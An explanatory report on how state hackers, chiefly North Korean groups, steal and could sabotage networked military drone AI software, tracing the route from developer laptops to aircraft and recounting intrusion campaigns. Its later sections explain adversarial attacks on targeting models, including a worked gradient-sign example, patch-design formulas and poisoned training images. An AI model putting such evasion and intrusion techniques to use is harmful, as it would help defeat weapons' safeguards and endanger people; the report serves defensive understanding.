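# Theft and exploitation of networked military AI software by state hackers

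## What military AI software consists of and where it connects

Military AI software consists of the code and trained AI models that armed forces use to fly drones, recognise targets in video and pass information between units and commanders. Commercial suppliers write much of it and sell the same product to several customers. Most of it depends on a network at some point for updates, mission plans or data. State hackers can copy the software and look for flaws that let them interfere with the machines that run it. North Korea's hackers have spent years breaking into defence companies in search of weapons designs, and such companies now hold AI software too.

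Whether a break-in at a supplier's office could affect a drone in the air depends on how the two are connected. The Shrike, a small strike drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, is a useful example because its software supplier publishes manuals. A pilot flies it using the view from its onboard camera. As Rozouvan reported in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine began to receive 50,000 Shrikes with a new onboard computer in July 2026, at the German government's expense. The computer, Skynode S, comes from the Swiss-American company Auterion and runs its operating system, AuterionOS. A French report, *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, put the price of a Shrike at about $400 before the change and nearly $2,000 after it, so the computer and its software account for roughly four-fifths of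 the finished weapon's price.

The pilot of a Shrike drone flies it to the area by hand, marks a target up to 800 metres away on the camera image and flips a switch. The drone then steers itself to the target. This makes it an autonomous system, meaning a machine whose software carries out part of a task without step-by-step human control.

### From the developer's laptop to the aircraft

The software begins as source code, which programmers write on their laptops. They keep the shared version on a repository server, which records each change and who made it. A system's codebase is all of its source code, including code its makers took from others. Auterion's programmers can change their codebase directly, and outsiders can change it indirectly, through the free code it includes. According to the Dronecode foundation, writing when the product line was new, Skynode computers run a commercial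 edition of PX4, a free autopilot created by Auterion's co-founder Lorenz Meier, and use MAVLink, an open message standard for drones. Anyone can read the free parts, so a thief would want the code Auterion has added. A programmer's laptop also connects to email, chat and the web, which makes it one of the more exposed points on the route.

Engineers train an AI model rather than write it line by line. To make one that finds a vehicle in a camera image, they collect pictures, label what is in them and run a training program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output fits the labels. The pictures are kept on storage servers, where labelling staff, sometimes contractors, can edit them. The weights are saved as an ordinary file that a thief can copy, and whoever has them can usually run the model.

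Changing the images used to train a weapon's software can change what it targets. At a June 2026 trial in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for drone swarms, some drones flagged white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations as targets, and human commanders rejected them. A defence official believed that the drones had relied on earlier training with white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. The official did not name the drones' makers. Nothing in the account suggests tampering, but a hostile edit to the training data could cause the same error, and no programmer would find it by reading the source code.

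A build server turns the source code into a program the drone can run and packages the model weights with it. Build engineers control this server, which connects to both the code repository and the place where customers download their software. The supplier can also use the server for code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature so that a machine can check who approved the software and that it is unaltered. People rarely inspect the finished package, so someone who controlled the build server could insert instructions that appear nowhere in the codebase, and the supplier's signature would mark them as approved.

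The finished package for Skynode is a single file containing both AuterionOS and the firmware that flies the aircraft. *Software Update*, a page of Auterion's manual, lists three ways to install it. The operator's control program can download and install it, a fleet manager can send it remotely from Auterion's cloud service, or a technician can load it from a computer, usually over a USB cable. Downloading the file requires an account and a registered Skynode. After the transfer, Skynode restarts, verifies the update and installs it, all within about five minutes. "Verify" can mean checking for damaged data or checking the maker's signature, and only a signature check stops a forged update.

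The cloud service, Auterion Suite, acts as the update server. It also stores flight logs, video and mission plans, forwards logs to the manufacturer and, as Auterion advertises, provides an interface for other companies' programs. Outside developers can offer apps for AuterionOS through Auterion's app store. Other drone makers direct their customers to Suite too. *Auterion Suite*, a chapter in DeltaQuad's manual, describes it as the place for logs and remote updates. Auterion markets Suite for commercial fleets, so a combat unit in Ukraine may well use a separate server or carry files by hand. That would change who can reach the update server, but the unit would still need a source for the update file.

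The ground control station is the computer and software from which operators plan missions and command drones. It stores maps, routes and mission files, which operators change daily, and software, which they or their administrators change occasionally. Auterion's station program both commands the drone and installs its updates, so one laptop or tablet connects to both the supplier's server and the drone. If the station has only a radio connection to the aircraft, the program prompts the operator to plug in a cable before it installs any update. According to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, hackers targeted similar flight-planning software in 2026 by planting a false update at the German drone maker Quantum Systems, which reached customers' servers but no aircraft.

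The data link is a radio connection between the station and the aircraft. It carries commands up and video and flight data down, and stores nothing for long. Anyone within range can listen and transmit, so encryption and a check on the sender have to protect it in place of physical barriers.

The Skynode S unit on the aircraft combines a flight controller, which keeps the drone stable and drives its motors, with a mission computer that has a dedicated processor for AI and computer vision (Auterion, *Skynode S*). The drone must be able to finish its mission without help, so it has to carry the operating system, the apps, the model weights and the current mission on board. An enemy who picks up a Shrike that failed to explode therefore gets a copy of the software without hacking the supplier, though encrypted storage can make it hard to read.

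A drone may be connected to a command and control platform, the software that links sensors, units, weapons and commanders. The platform holds positions, sensor reports, target lists and orders. Staff officers and operators change this data, administrators and suppliers change the software, and the platform connects to nearly every other system. A small strike drone can fly without one, but once the drone's video or target reports feed into the platform, a fault in either can affect the other.

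### Flaws, exploits and what they damage

Security specialists call a flaw in any of these parts a vulnerability if it lets someone do what the designers meant to forbid. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, including weaknesses in procedures as well as programs. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, also includes settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

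Suppose that the Shrike's ground station reads mission files carelessly, so that a malformed file makes it run commands hidden inside. That is a software defect. An update server that still accepts its factory password has a fault in its configuration. And a flight controller that obeys every message from the mission computer may be safe enough until somebody connects the mission computer to a network, at which point two sound parts have made one unsound system. (All three are invented cases.)

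An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as the malformed file in the first of these cases. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know of it. Among official definitions, NIST's *zero day attack* covers only previously unknown flaws, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), also includes known flaws that have no fix. For a unit at the front, this difference may matter less than when its drones were last updated, because a drone that missed the fix is as vulnerable as it was before the fix existed.

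The connections of military AI software matter as much as the quality of its code. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker is able to use it and has a path to reach it. A ground station with carelessly written code, for example, is dangerous only if a hostile file can get onto it.

Specialists classify the damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, such as the Shrike's model weights or its video. Integrity means that nobody has altered the software or data without authority, so the mission file on board is the one the operator planned. Availability means that the system works when the unit needs it. A drone that fails to start has lost only availability.

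Theft of the software is a breach of confidentiality. The thief takes a copy and every drone flies as before, so the owner may not notice for months. Exploitation of a drone in service changes what it does or stops it, which is a breach of integrity or availability. Exploitation is also harder, because the attacker must reach a particular machine and make the attack work there, while a thief needs only one good copy from any point on the software's route.

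Theft can make sabotage easier. An attacker who has the source code can search it for vulnerabilities on their own computers without setting off alarms, and rehearse an exploit on a replica of the ground station until it works. With the model's weights, they can look for images that mislead it. Stolen passwords or signing keys may provide access that a software flaw alone does not. However, any later update may remove the flaw the attacker was counting on, and many thieves only want to build their own drone.

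### Jamming and spoofing

Most of the electronic interference that drones meet at the front does not depend on software flaws. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver treats as real, such as a satellite navigation signal that gives the wrong position. Both are forms of electronic warfare, which means obstructing or misleading an enemy's communications and electronically guided weapons. The Kyiv Independent describes jamming as just one example of it.

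Quantum Systems has faced both signal interference and a false update. Late in 2022, its reconnaissance drones in Ukraine began crashing on their way home. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* reports that the company's engineers traced the crashes to Russian interference with satellite navigation signals, which involved no break-in to any system. The company responded with AI-based software that served as an extra pilot and a manual mode that let soldiers land the aircraft with an Xbox controller. The false update of 2026 was a different kind of attack, which a better antenna would not have stopped.

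A jammer affects any receivers in range, no matter who wrote their software, and the effect ends when the transmitter shuts off or the drone leaves the area. Hostile code works at any distance from its author, stays until somebody removes it, and can turn up on every machine that received the same file. This distinction is less clear at the data link. If a drone accepts a forged command because its designers left out a check on the sender, the attack arrives by radio but exploits a vulnerability that a software update can fix.

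Jamming has also led to more software on board drones. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that recognises patterns on the ground, such as crossroads, to correct its position when it gets lost. The Shrike's new computer addresses the same problem. Each solution adds code and models that attackers can steal or search for flaws.

### How many forces share the same software

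In November 2026 Auterion and SkyFall announced plans for a joint factory in Germany, where every drone would combine a SkyFall airframe with Auterion's electronics and AuterionOS. Meier said at the time that the two companies had delivered over 50,000 drones with terminal guidance and target detection to Ukrainian units, according to LB.ua's *Українська SkyFall і німецька Auterion створять спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026). Auterion's software also goes into other makers' aircraft. Auterion's joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix has a contract for thousands of heavier, longer-range strike drones, according to Evertiq's *Auterion Airlogix JV receives contract for AI-guided strike systems* (2026).

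At least seven armed forces, including those of the United States, Taiwan and European countries, have ordered drones with the company's technology, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA. Meier put the number of autonomous strikes in Ukraine at 6,000; a representative of the Ukrainian forces said he was unable to comment. Nearly all these figures come from the company, which has a commercial interest in them. The delivery numbers are firmer because a government contract backs them. The number of customers is weak evidence of how much code any two of them share, because versions, apps and settings vary.

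Auterion also sells swarm software called Nemyx. Any compatible drone can join a Nemyx swarm through a software update, according to Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc* (2026). This appeals to buyers because they get a new weapon without new hardware. It also means that one file can change how many existing drones behave, and that drones that used to fly alone begin to exchange data with each other.

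Britain is at a much earlier stage. The British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a test swarm of eight aircraft. Two industry teams, one led by Saab's BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, demonstrated rival systems for Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. Dstl wants open architectures so that the army can adapt the system as threats change. Open architectures also let more suppliers connect their software to the system.

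In the US Army, the sharing happens higher up, in the command and control platform. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced a common data layer for Next Generation Command and Control. An internal Army memo had faulted an early prototype of the system on security grounds in 2025. Anduril leads the work and connects its Lattice software to Palantir's Foundry. A third company, Raft, supplies registries and tools that translate data between formats. Two divisions are to adopt the common components first. In a May 2026 exercise, one of them, the 25th Infantry Division, brought sensors, fires (artillery and similar weapons) and airspace management together on one data platform, working simultaneously from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines.

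### Drones that finish without a link

At the other extreme, a Shrike drone in its final approach needs neither satellite navigation nor a radio connection, Rozouvan notes, and steers by its camera alone. During those seconds an attacker has no command to forge, and jamming the link achieves little. The attacker is left mainly with the camera, which could be fooled by an adversarial example, an input altered so that an AI model misjudges it. But without the link, the operator cannot call the drone back if its software is wrong.

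Everything the drone uses in those seconds is loaded before take-off. A Swedish drone that picked and struck its own target in 2026 still relied on a human-drawn map (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026). Anyone able to alter such a map beforehand could send the drone to the wrong place without using radio. Drones also keep receiving new software. Auterion says that feedback from front-line units reaches SkyFall's engineers every week, and each software improvement they make has to travel from a developer's laptop to the aircraft along the route that an attacker would use.

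## North Korea's record against defence firms and how its hackers get in

The North Korean hackers who break into defence firms work for the state, and at least some belong to its military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB). The FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), a joint advisory by eight American, South Korean and British agencies, places one such group in the RGB's 3rd Bureau, with bases in Pyongyang and in Sinuiju, a city on the Chinese border. Outside analysts call the group Andariel.

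Analysts use Andariel, Lazarus and Kimsuky as labels for break-ins that share tools, servers and kinds of target. Microsoft's name for Andariel is Onyx Sleet and Google's is APT45, and two companies may disagree about which break-ins belong to a group. An analyst who blames Lazarus for an attack usually means that it closely resembles earlier Lazarus attacks, and seldom identifies the office or person responsible.

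South Korean police used to see the three North Korean hacking groups as dividing up their targets, with Kimsuky mainly attacking government agencies and politicians, Lazarus financial institutions and Andariel military bodies. In 2024 an investigator said that all three had attacked defence companies at about the same time, and the police suspected a direct order from North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, according to Asia Business Daily.

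The hackers want both money and weapons technology, and they sometimes use the money to fund theft of the technology. Andariel attacked American hospitals with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. It laundered the payments through China and used them to rent servers, from which it broke into defence contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*. According to the advisory, the group has carried out ransomware attacks and espionage on the same day, in some cases against the same victim. A defence firm that finds ransomware on its network may therefore have had designs stolen as well.

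### What they have taken from defence organisations

In September 2016 hackers broke into the Defence Integrated Data Center, part of the South Korean military's network. A year later Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament for the ruling party, said that they had copied 235 gigabytes of military documents, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data*. The documents included Operational Plan 5015, the joint plan with the United States for all-out war, which reportedly contains procedures for killing the North's leaders. DW reported that Rhee also said nobody had yet identified the contents of 80 per cent of the documents.

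Most of the public evidence for this case comes through one politician, Rhee. Courthouse News, citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reported that the defence ministry gave him the information in reply to a formal request. The ministry's spokesperson declined to comment on his claim, and The Washington Times (2017) described the North Koreans only as suspects. Rhee listed war plans and details of exercises, which a hacker can use to learn an enemy's intentions but not to build or disable a weapon.

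In December 2023 Seoul police reported that Lazarus had stolen sensitive information about anti-aircraft systems from several firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean defense industry* (2023). Four months later South Korea's national police announced that North Korean hackers had breached ten defence companies in 18 months and taken technical data, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers have stolen technical data*. These breaches were the first confirmed campaign in which Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky all took part.

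In one of those cases, which began in November 2022, Lazarus broke into a company's outward-facing server, planted malicious code and took control of the internal network. It then sent data from six computers to cloud storage abroad, according to The Korea Times (2024). Some of the computers belonged to the development team, and some victims in the wider campaign did not know about the thefts until the police contacted them (The Record).

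The police attributed the attacks to North Korea partly because of the internet addresses the hackers used and how they rerouted their traffic, Rappler reported. Hackers can rent or borrow addresses anywhere, so this would be weak evidence alone. The national intelligence service took part in the investigation, which makes the finding more credible, but the police did not name the companies, and outsiders cannot check the finding.

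The joint advisory of July 2024 covers a wider range of targets. Andariel has looked for information on tanks, torpedoes, fighter aircraft, drones, missile defence, radar and autonomous underwater vehicles. The agencies' examples of what it wants are contract specifications, parts lists, design drawings and engineering documents, not source code or model weights, although they do list "modeling and simulation services" as a target. However, some of the group's malware searched victims' computers for military keywords in English and Korean. A search like that would pick up a drone maker's code along with its drawings if both were in the same folders.

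Eight agencies from three countries signed this attribution, which makes it the firmest in the public record. The agencies say it is weaker when Andariel uses free or commercial tools that any hacker can get, as it often does, because they must then recognise its work by finding its custom malware or servers it has used before.

A grand jury in Kansas indicted one alleged member, Rim Jong Hyok, the day before the advisory came out. Prosecutors say he and others broke into American, South Korean and Taiwanese defence contractors, two US Air Force bases and the office of NASA's inspector general, and stole terabytes of data. They say the stolen data included "old technical information related to military aircraft" and limited material on maritime and uranium-processing projects. The hackers had access to NASA's system for more than three months and took more than 17 gigabytes of unclassified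 data, according to SecurityWeek. The Justice Department notes that an indictment is merely an allegation.

### A job offer with a spying tool attached

*North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes the case closest to drone software. ESET found that Lazarus had attacked three makers of military equipment in Central and Southeastern Europe. One of them helps to produce at least two drone models used in Ukraine, where North Korean troops may have encountered them. It also supplies parts for single-rotor drones, a helicopter-like type that North Korea is trying to develop. Two of the three firms work on drone components or software, according to *ESET*, a summary of the research by the news aggregator Particle.

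ESET considers it almost certain that the attackers got in by deceiving staff. It regards the attacks as part of Operation DreamJob, its name for a series of Lazarus campaigns that use false offers of well-paid or prestigious jobs. The target usually receives a job description and a PDF reader to open it with.

The attackers have altered the document reader. They take open-source programs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, add a routine that loads their own software, and build new copies. Security specialists call such programs trojanised. The altered reader still displays the document, so the employee has little reason to suspect it.

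Lazarus then has to get its main tool past antivirus software, which may recognise it because the group has used it against many victims. The attackers therefore run several small programs first, each of which unpacks or downloads the next. Windows programs use shared functions stored in files called libraries, and in the 2025 attacks Lazarus also put a false library where a program expected a real one. The false library started the next stage of the attack and passed the program's ordinary requests to the real library, so the program seemed to work normally.

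The last program in the chain is ScoringMathTea, a remote-access tool with about 40 commands that gives the attackers full control of the computer. They can read and change files, start and stop programs, collect information about the machine and run anything else they send from their own server. If the computer's owner is a programmer, they can also try to reach whatever that person is logged in to, including the repository server.

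ESET suspects that the attackers aimed to steal designs, but it names no stolen file. It infers this goal from the choice of victims and from the word "drone" inside one of the attackers' programs. ESET attributes the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence. The group had used the same main tool and the same kind of trojanised software for nearly three years. ESET had already seen the tool at a Polish defence company, a British industrial automation firm and an Italian aerospace company, among others. According to Peter Kálnai, the researcher who discovered the attacks, the group changes its programs enough to evade scanners but not enough to hide its identity.

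A managed developer machine, where the employer controls the programs and settings, makes this kind of attack harder. The employer can block every program that is not on an approved list. The check must cover a program's signature or exact contents, because a trojanised PDF reader can have the same name as the real one, and it must also cover libraries. Approved lists suit an accounts department better than a software team, because programmers build and run new programs all day. A strict list slows them down, so companies tend to make exceptions for them.

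An employee may also open the job offer at home. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* reports that attackers approach defence contractors' staff through their personal email, which the employer's security systems often do not monitor. A company can reduce the damage by letting only managed machines connect to its repository, but it can do little about what employees tell a fake recruiter.

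### Programmers hired under false names

North Korean programmers can also get in by applying for remote jobs under false identities. Those who are hired receive a salary, a laptop and a login. An accomplice in the employer's country may keep the laptop at home and leave it switched on, so that the worker appears to log in from there. These workers are partly after the salary, and may do the job competently for months.

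Google included these workers in its February 2026 study of threats to the defence industry. According to SecurityWeek, North Korean groups use them at defence firms both to spy and to earn money. There is more public evidence from the cryptocurrency business. The Straits Times reported in *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says* that Chainalysis, which traces digital currency payments, had found that IT workers placed inside crypto firms gained privileged access and helped North Korea carry out damaging thefts.

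An employee like this at a drone software company would not need an exploit to steal code. They could copy the parts of the codebase they work on, and this would look like normal work in the company's records. They could also attempt sabotage by proposing changes to the code.

An identity check at hiring can miss North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, because the person in the interview may not be the person who does the work. Employers need to repeat the check during employment. They can hand over the laptop in person, hold unannounced video calls, look for remote-control software on the machine and compare the worker's claimed address with where the salary goes. An accomplice can defeat some of these checks by turning up in person. If a real citizen has lent their identity, every document will be genuine. Some firms hire through agencies and never see the documents.

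Restricting access to code repositories limits what a fake employee can take. Under the principle of least privilege, each user and program gets only the access its task requires. Someone who works on the map screen of a ground control station, for example, does not need the model weights that the drone uses to follow a target. But many small companies let every programmer see the whole codebase because it makes the work faster. Somebody also has to work on the most sensitive part, and protecting that part depends on how well the company checks that person.

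### Small contractors and maintenance firms

Two of the South Korean cases began at another company. Around October 2022 Andariel obtained the login of an employee at a firm that did remote IT maintenance for a defence contractor. It used the account to infect servers with malware and steal defence technology data, according to Dark Reading's *North Korea APT Triumvirate Spied on South Korean Defense Industry for Years*. A maintenance firm is a useful target because its staff have a legitimate reason to log in from outside, often with wide powers over the customer's systems. It may also spend much less on security than the customer.

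From April to July 2023, Kimsuky exploited a vulnerability in the email server of a company that worked with a defence firm. The server let anyone download, without logging in, large files that staff had sent by email. This exposed the defence firm's technical data.

Phishing-resistant login would have made Andariel's theft harder. With this kind of login, users prove their identity with a physical key or a secret stored on their device, which works only with the genuine site, so a stolen password is not enough. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, Luke McNamara of Google argues that identity has become the industry's security boundary. But a tool such as ScoringMathTea runs on the employee's own computer, so attackers can wait until the employee has logged in and then use the open session.

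The customer can also restrict a maintenance account by opening it only for an agreed job, confining it to the machines that need work, and recording each session. But repairs are often urgent and may require administrator access, so customers tend to loosen these limits when something breaks.

None of this would have protected the files on the partner's email server. The defence firm could have kept its designs in a store it controlled and let the partner view them there. But a supplier that makes parts eventually needs the drawings, and the customer then depends on the supplier's security. Contracts can require security standards, but a firm with a dozen employees may not be able to meet them.

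### Unpatched servers and the way out

Andariel usually got in through web servers with known vulnerabilities that their owners had not fixed, such as Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of free software. It then installed a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker send commands to the server over the internet. The agencies list more than 40 vulnerabilities that the group has researched. One is in TeamCity, a product that companies use to run build servers, though Andariel may not have exploited it.

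Companies can close this route by installing fixes promptly, and the indictment describes victims who had not done so. Prompt patching does not protect against zero-days, and it also requires a company to know about every server it has connected to the internet, including those a project team set up and forgot.

Once inside, the hackers gathered files into compressed archives. They often logged in to their own cloud storage accounts from the victim's network and uploaded the archives there. Monitoring of outgoing data is meant to catch this by raising an alarm when a computer sends an unusual amount or sends it somewhere new. It works best when the data is stolen quickly. If the hackers spread the 17 gigabytes from NASA evenly over three months, they sent less than 200 megabytes a day, about as much as an employee might upload in ordinary work. An AI model small enough to run on a drone could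 be uploaded all at once without attracting notice.

A company can better protect its files by allowing uploads only to its own storage accounts. But software developers exchange files with outside services every day, and hackers could send stolen files through any service the company permits.

### What the Binance theft shows about skill and scale

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. WVPE's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that they moved most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. TRM blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that many analysts count as part of Lazarus, and the FBI formally agreed within days. President Trump then said, "We don't know if it's North Korea", as Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported.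 His Justice Department has since described the thieves as members of the North Korean military.

Binance said the attackers had compromised the laptop of an engineer who helped run the exchange's systems. From there they reached a service container, an isolated environment running one of the company's programs, and submitted withdrawals, according to TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026). Binance later found other points of breach. How the hackers got onto the laptop is still unclear. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* (2026) claims that they used AI to impersonate Binance's managers, while others have guessed that they used a fake job offer or a romance scam.

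Engineers at a drone software company similarly have laptops that can reach the build or update server. The Binance theft shows that North Korean hackers can get from such a laptop to an important system and act before anyone stops them. It is weaker evidence that they could alter a drone's software. Stolen currency is valuable as soon as it is moved, but a saboteur would have to understand an unfamiliar product and make a change that survives testing.

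North Korea will keep less than the $6.3 billion taken from the exchange. By 12 November the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of it, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026). TRM puts North Korea's total crypto thefts for 2026 at $7.4 billion, about 85 per cent of which came from this one theft. In 2025 the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, made up three-quarters of a total of $2 billion, by Chainalysis's count. The annual totals therefore depend mostly on whether one very large theft succeeded. They do not measure the number of break-ins or include stolen designs.

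Most of the activity behind these numbers is done for money, including a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer, which brought in more than $400 million in 18 months. The hackers take over a victim's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. In the meeting, they play recorded or deepfake video of someone the target knows, fake a technical fault and offer a "fix" that installs malware. The hackers increasingly target people who maintain open-source software, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOJ Seizes $1.2B From Binance Theft, Disrupts FaceStealer* (2026). This could affect drone makers too, because whoever controls a maintainer's account may be able to insert code into other companies' products, as in the compromise of the Axios software package.

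AI has made this kind of deception easier to prepare. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly used AI in late 2025 to research targets, deceive people and write malware. A group that Google links to Lazarus used the company's Gemini chatbot to gather public information and plan campaigns. A chatbot can summarise a drone engineer's career, which makes a convincing job offer easier to write, and the sender no longer needs good English. The 2024 advisory had noted Andariel's poor English, including malware that repeatedly named its supposed maker as "Microsoft Cooperation".

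North Korean hackers are persistent and practised at deceiving staff, and they can move fast once they have prepared a theft. Many of their successful attacks on defence firms relied on stolen passwords and old software flaws, which ordinary security measures can guard against.

### How Russia, China and Iran go about it

China is more active than North Korea in this field. In recent years it has run more campaigns than any other country, according to Google's *How we're helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, and it has persistently targeted the defence sector. Its hackers often enter through edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. Security software on employees' computers does not monitor these devices, so a managed laptop offers little protection. Chinese groups also route their traffic through hijacked home and office equipment, which makes the traffic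 look local and the attackers harder to identify.

Iran's methods are closer to North Korea's. One Iranian group ran fake recruitment sites in the names of aerospace companies and drone makers, and another spread malware through CV-writing and personality-test programs, according to The Hacker News (2026) in its account of Google's February study. The defences against Operation DreamJob also apply to these methods.

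Russian operations concentrate on the war in Ukraine, and many target soldiers rather than companies. One group sent drone operators a questionnaire to learn about them, and sent them malware through messaging apps. It also built a website that imitated a Ukrainian military AI company, because soldiers would trust the company's name. The site spread GREYBATTLE, Android malware that steals passwords and data. Google did not report a break-in at the company.

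A suspected Russian group disguised another piece of Android malware as an update for Kropyva, a combat control system that Ukrainian forces use. Other malware collected files from specialised battlefield apps on soldiers' phones. Attacks like these can expose a unit's data without access to the supplier's codebase, and the supplier's security does little to prevent them. The unit has to make sure its members install software only from a source it controls, which is difficult at the front, where soldiers often use their own phones and share programs over messaging apps.

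## What stolen code and model weights give the thief

A thief who has copied a drone's code and model weights can try to build the same weapon, learn how the original behaves, work out how to deceive its AI model, or search its software for flaws. Building a copy takes much more than the stolen files, while deceiving the model requires little more than a computer and a printer. Researchers have tried to deceive AI models many times, but their methods often fail outdoors.

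### Building a copy

A thief who has an AI model's weights can skip training, which is the expensive part of making the model. The stolen file works as well as the original, and the thief can copy it onto any number of machines. By contrast, stolen engine drawings are useful only to someone who can build the engine.

A stolen model is only one part of a weapon. It turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, and other software has to turn that list into steering commands. Engineers usually adapt a model to one kind of processor, so a thief who cannot buy that processor has to adapt the model to another. A model trained on images from one camera may also do worse with images from another, particularly if one camera records heat and the other visible light.

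A thief may get more from a stolen model by training it further on their own pictures. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used this method to build a detector for cars seen from the air. It started with YOLOv3, a free detection model that had learned from everyday photographs, and trained it on a public collection of more than 25,000 overhead images. This example also suggests that some stolen models are less useful to a thief than their owners fear, because anyone can start from a free model for a simple job such as finding vehicles.

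### Learning how the weapon behaves

An enemy who has the source code can read the exact rules a drone follows, including how high the model's confidence must be before the drone attacks, how long it searches after losing a target, and what it does when its radio link fails. For instance, if a drone gives up a few seconds after losing sight of its target, a driver who knows this needs to stay under cover for only that long.

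*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits a rule used by drones that follow people. The drone's software draws a box around the person in the camera image and flies the drone so that the box stays the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracking model draw a smaller box, so the drone flies close enough to be caught with a net gun. Drone engineers know this rule well, but a military drone may follow rules that its maker keeps secret, and stolen code would reveal them.

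With the weights, the thief can find the model's limits without any mathematics. They can run the model on pictures of their own vehicles under nets, in snow or at various distances, and note when it misses them. Anyone with the weights of the models in the Swarm Forge trial might have discovered in advance that white pickups would trigger them. However, a thief who has only the supplier's files will not see the settings that operators choose in the mission file.

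### Deceiving the model with its own weights

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and structure and uses them to calculate an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published one of the basic methods in 2014:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightness values, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The attacker raises the loss by changing the pixels, without changing the weights that training adjusted to lower it.

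The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Calculating it exactly requires the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is how much the attacker changes each pixel.

Many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Take a very simple model that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, so that a positive total means "vehicle". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and ε is 0.02, or about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. All 10,000 changes then push the score the same way:

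10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

An image that scored +1 now scores −1, and the model no longer detects a vehicle. If the weights were all of equal size, random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. The attack moves the score about 100 times as far because the attacker knows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

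Real detection models are nonlinear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2014 method and three more elaborate ones, including this step-by-step kind, on simulated objects. Success rates ranged from 41 to 57 per cent, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

### From pixels to paint

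An enemy on the ground can alter what a drone's camera records only by changing the scene in front of it, usually with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. The patch covers a small area, but its colours can differ from the surroundings as strongly as the printer allows.

To design one, the attacker pastes a trial pattern into many pictures of the target, at different sizes and angles and in different light, and adjusts it until the model's scores fall. Woo and Lee adjusted theirs to lower this quantity for each picture:

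highest detection score + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV

NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, or total variation, rises when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. In digital tests, a patch for the ground around a car lowered the model's scores by 33 per cent on average without smoothing, by 81 per cent with a smoothing weight of 1, and by 47 per cent with a weight of 40, which left an almost uniform colour.

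### What happens outdoors

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the first real-world attacks of this kind on a car detector. Woo and Lee's study uses a similar design. It compares patches of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs with strips laid around the cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the model.

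On the computer, the strips cut detection scores by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. Outdoors, the roof patch did better. From 40 metres, cars with a roof patch kept between 20 and 34 per cent of their normal score, while those surrounded by strips kept 43 or 75 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. From 60 metres, cars with a roof patch kept between 21 and 75 per cent of their normal score, depending on the car and the light.

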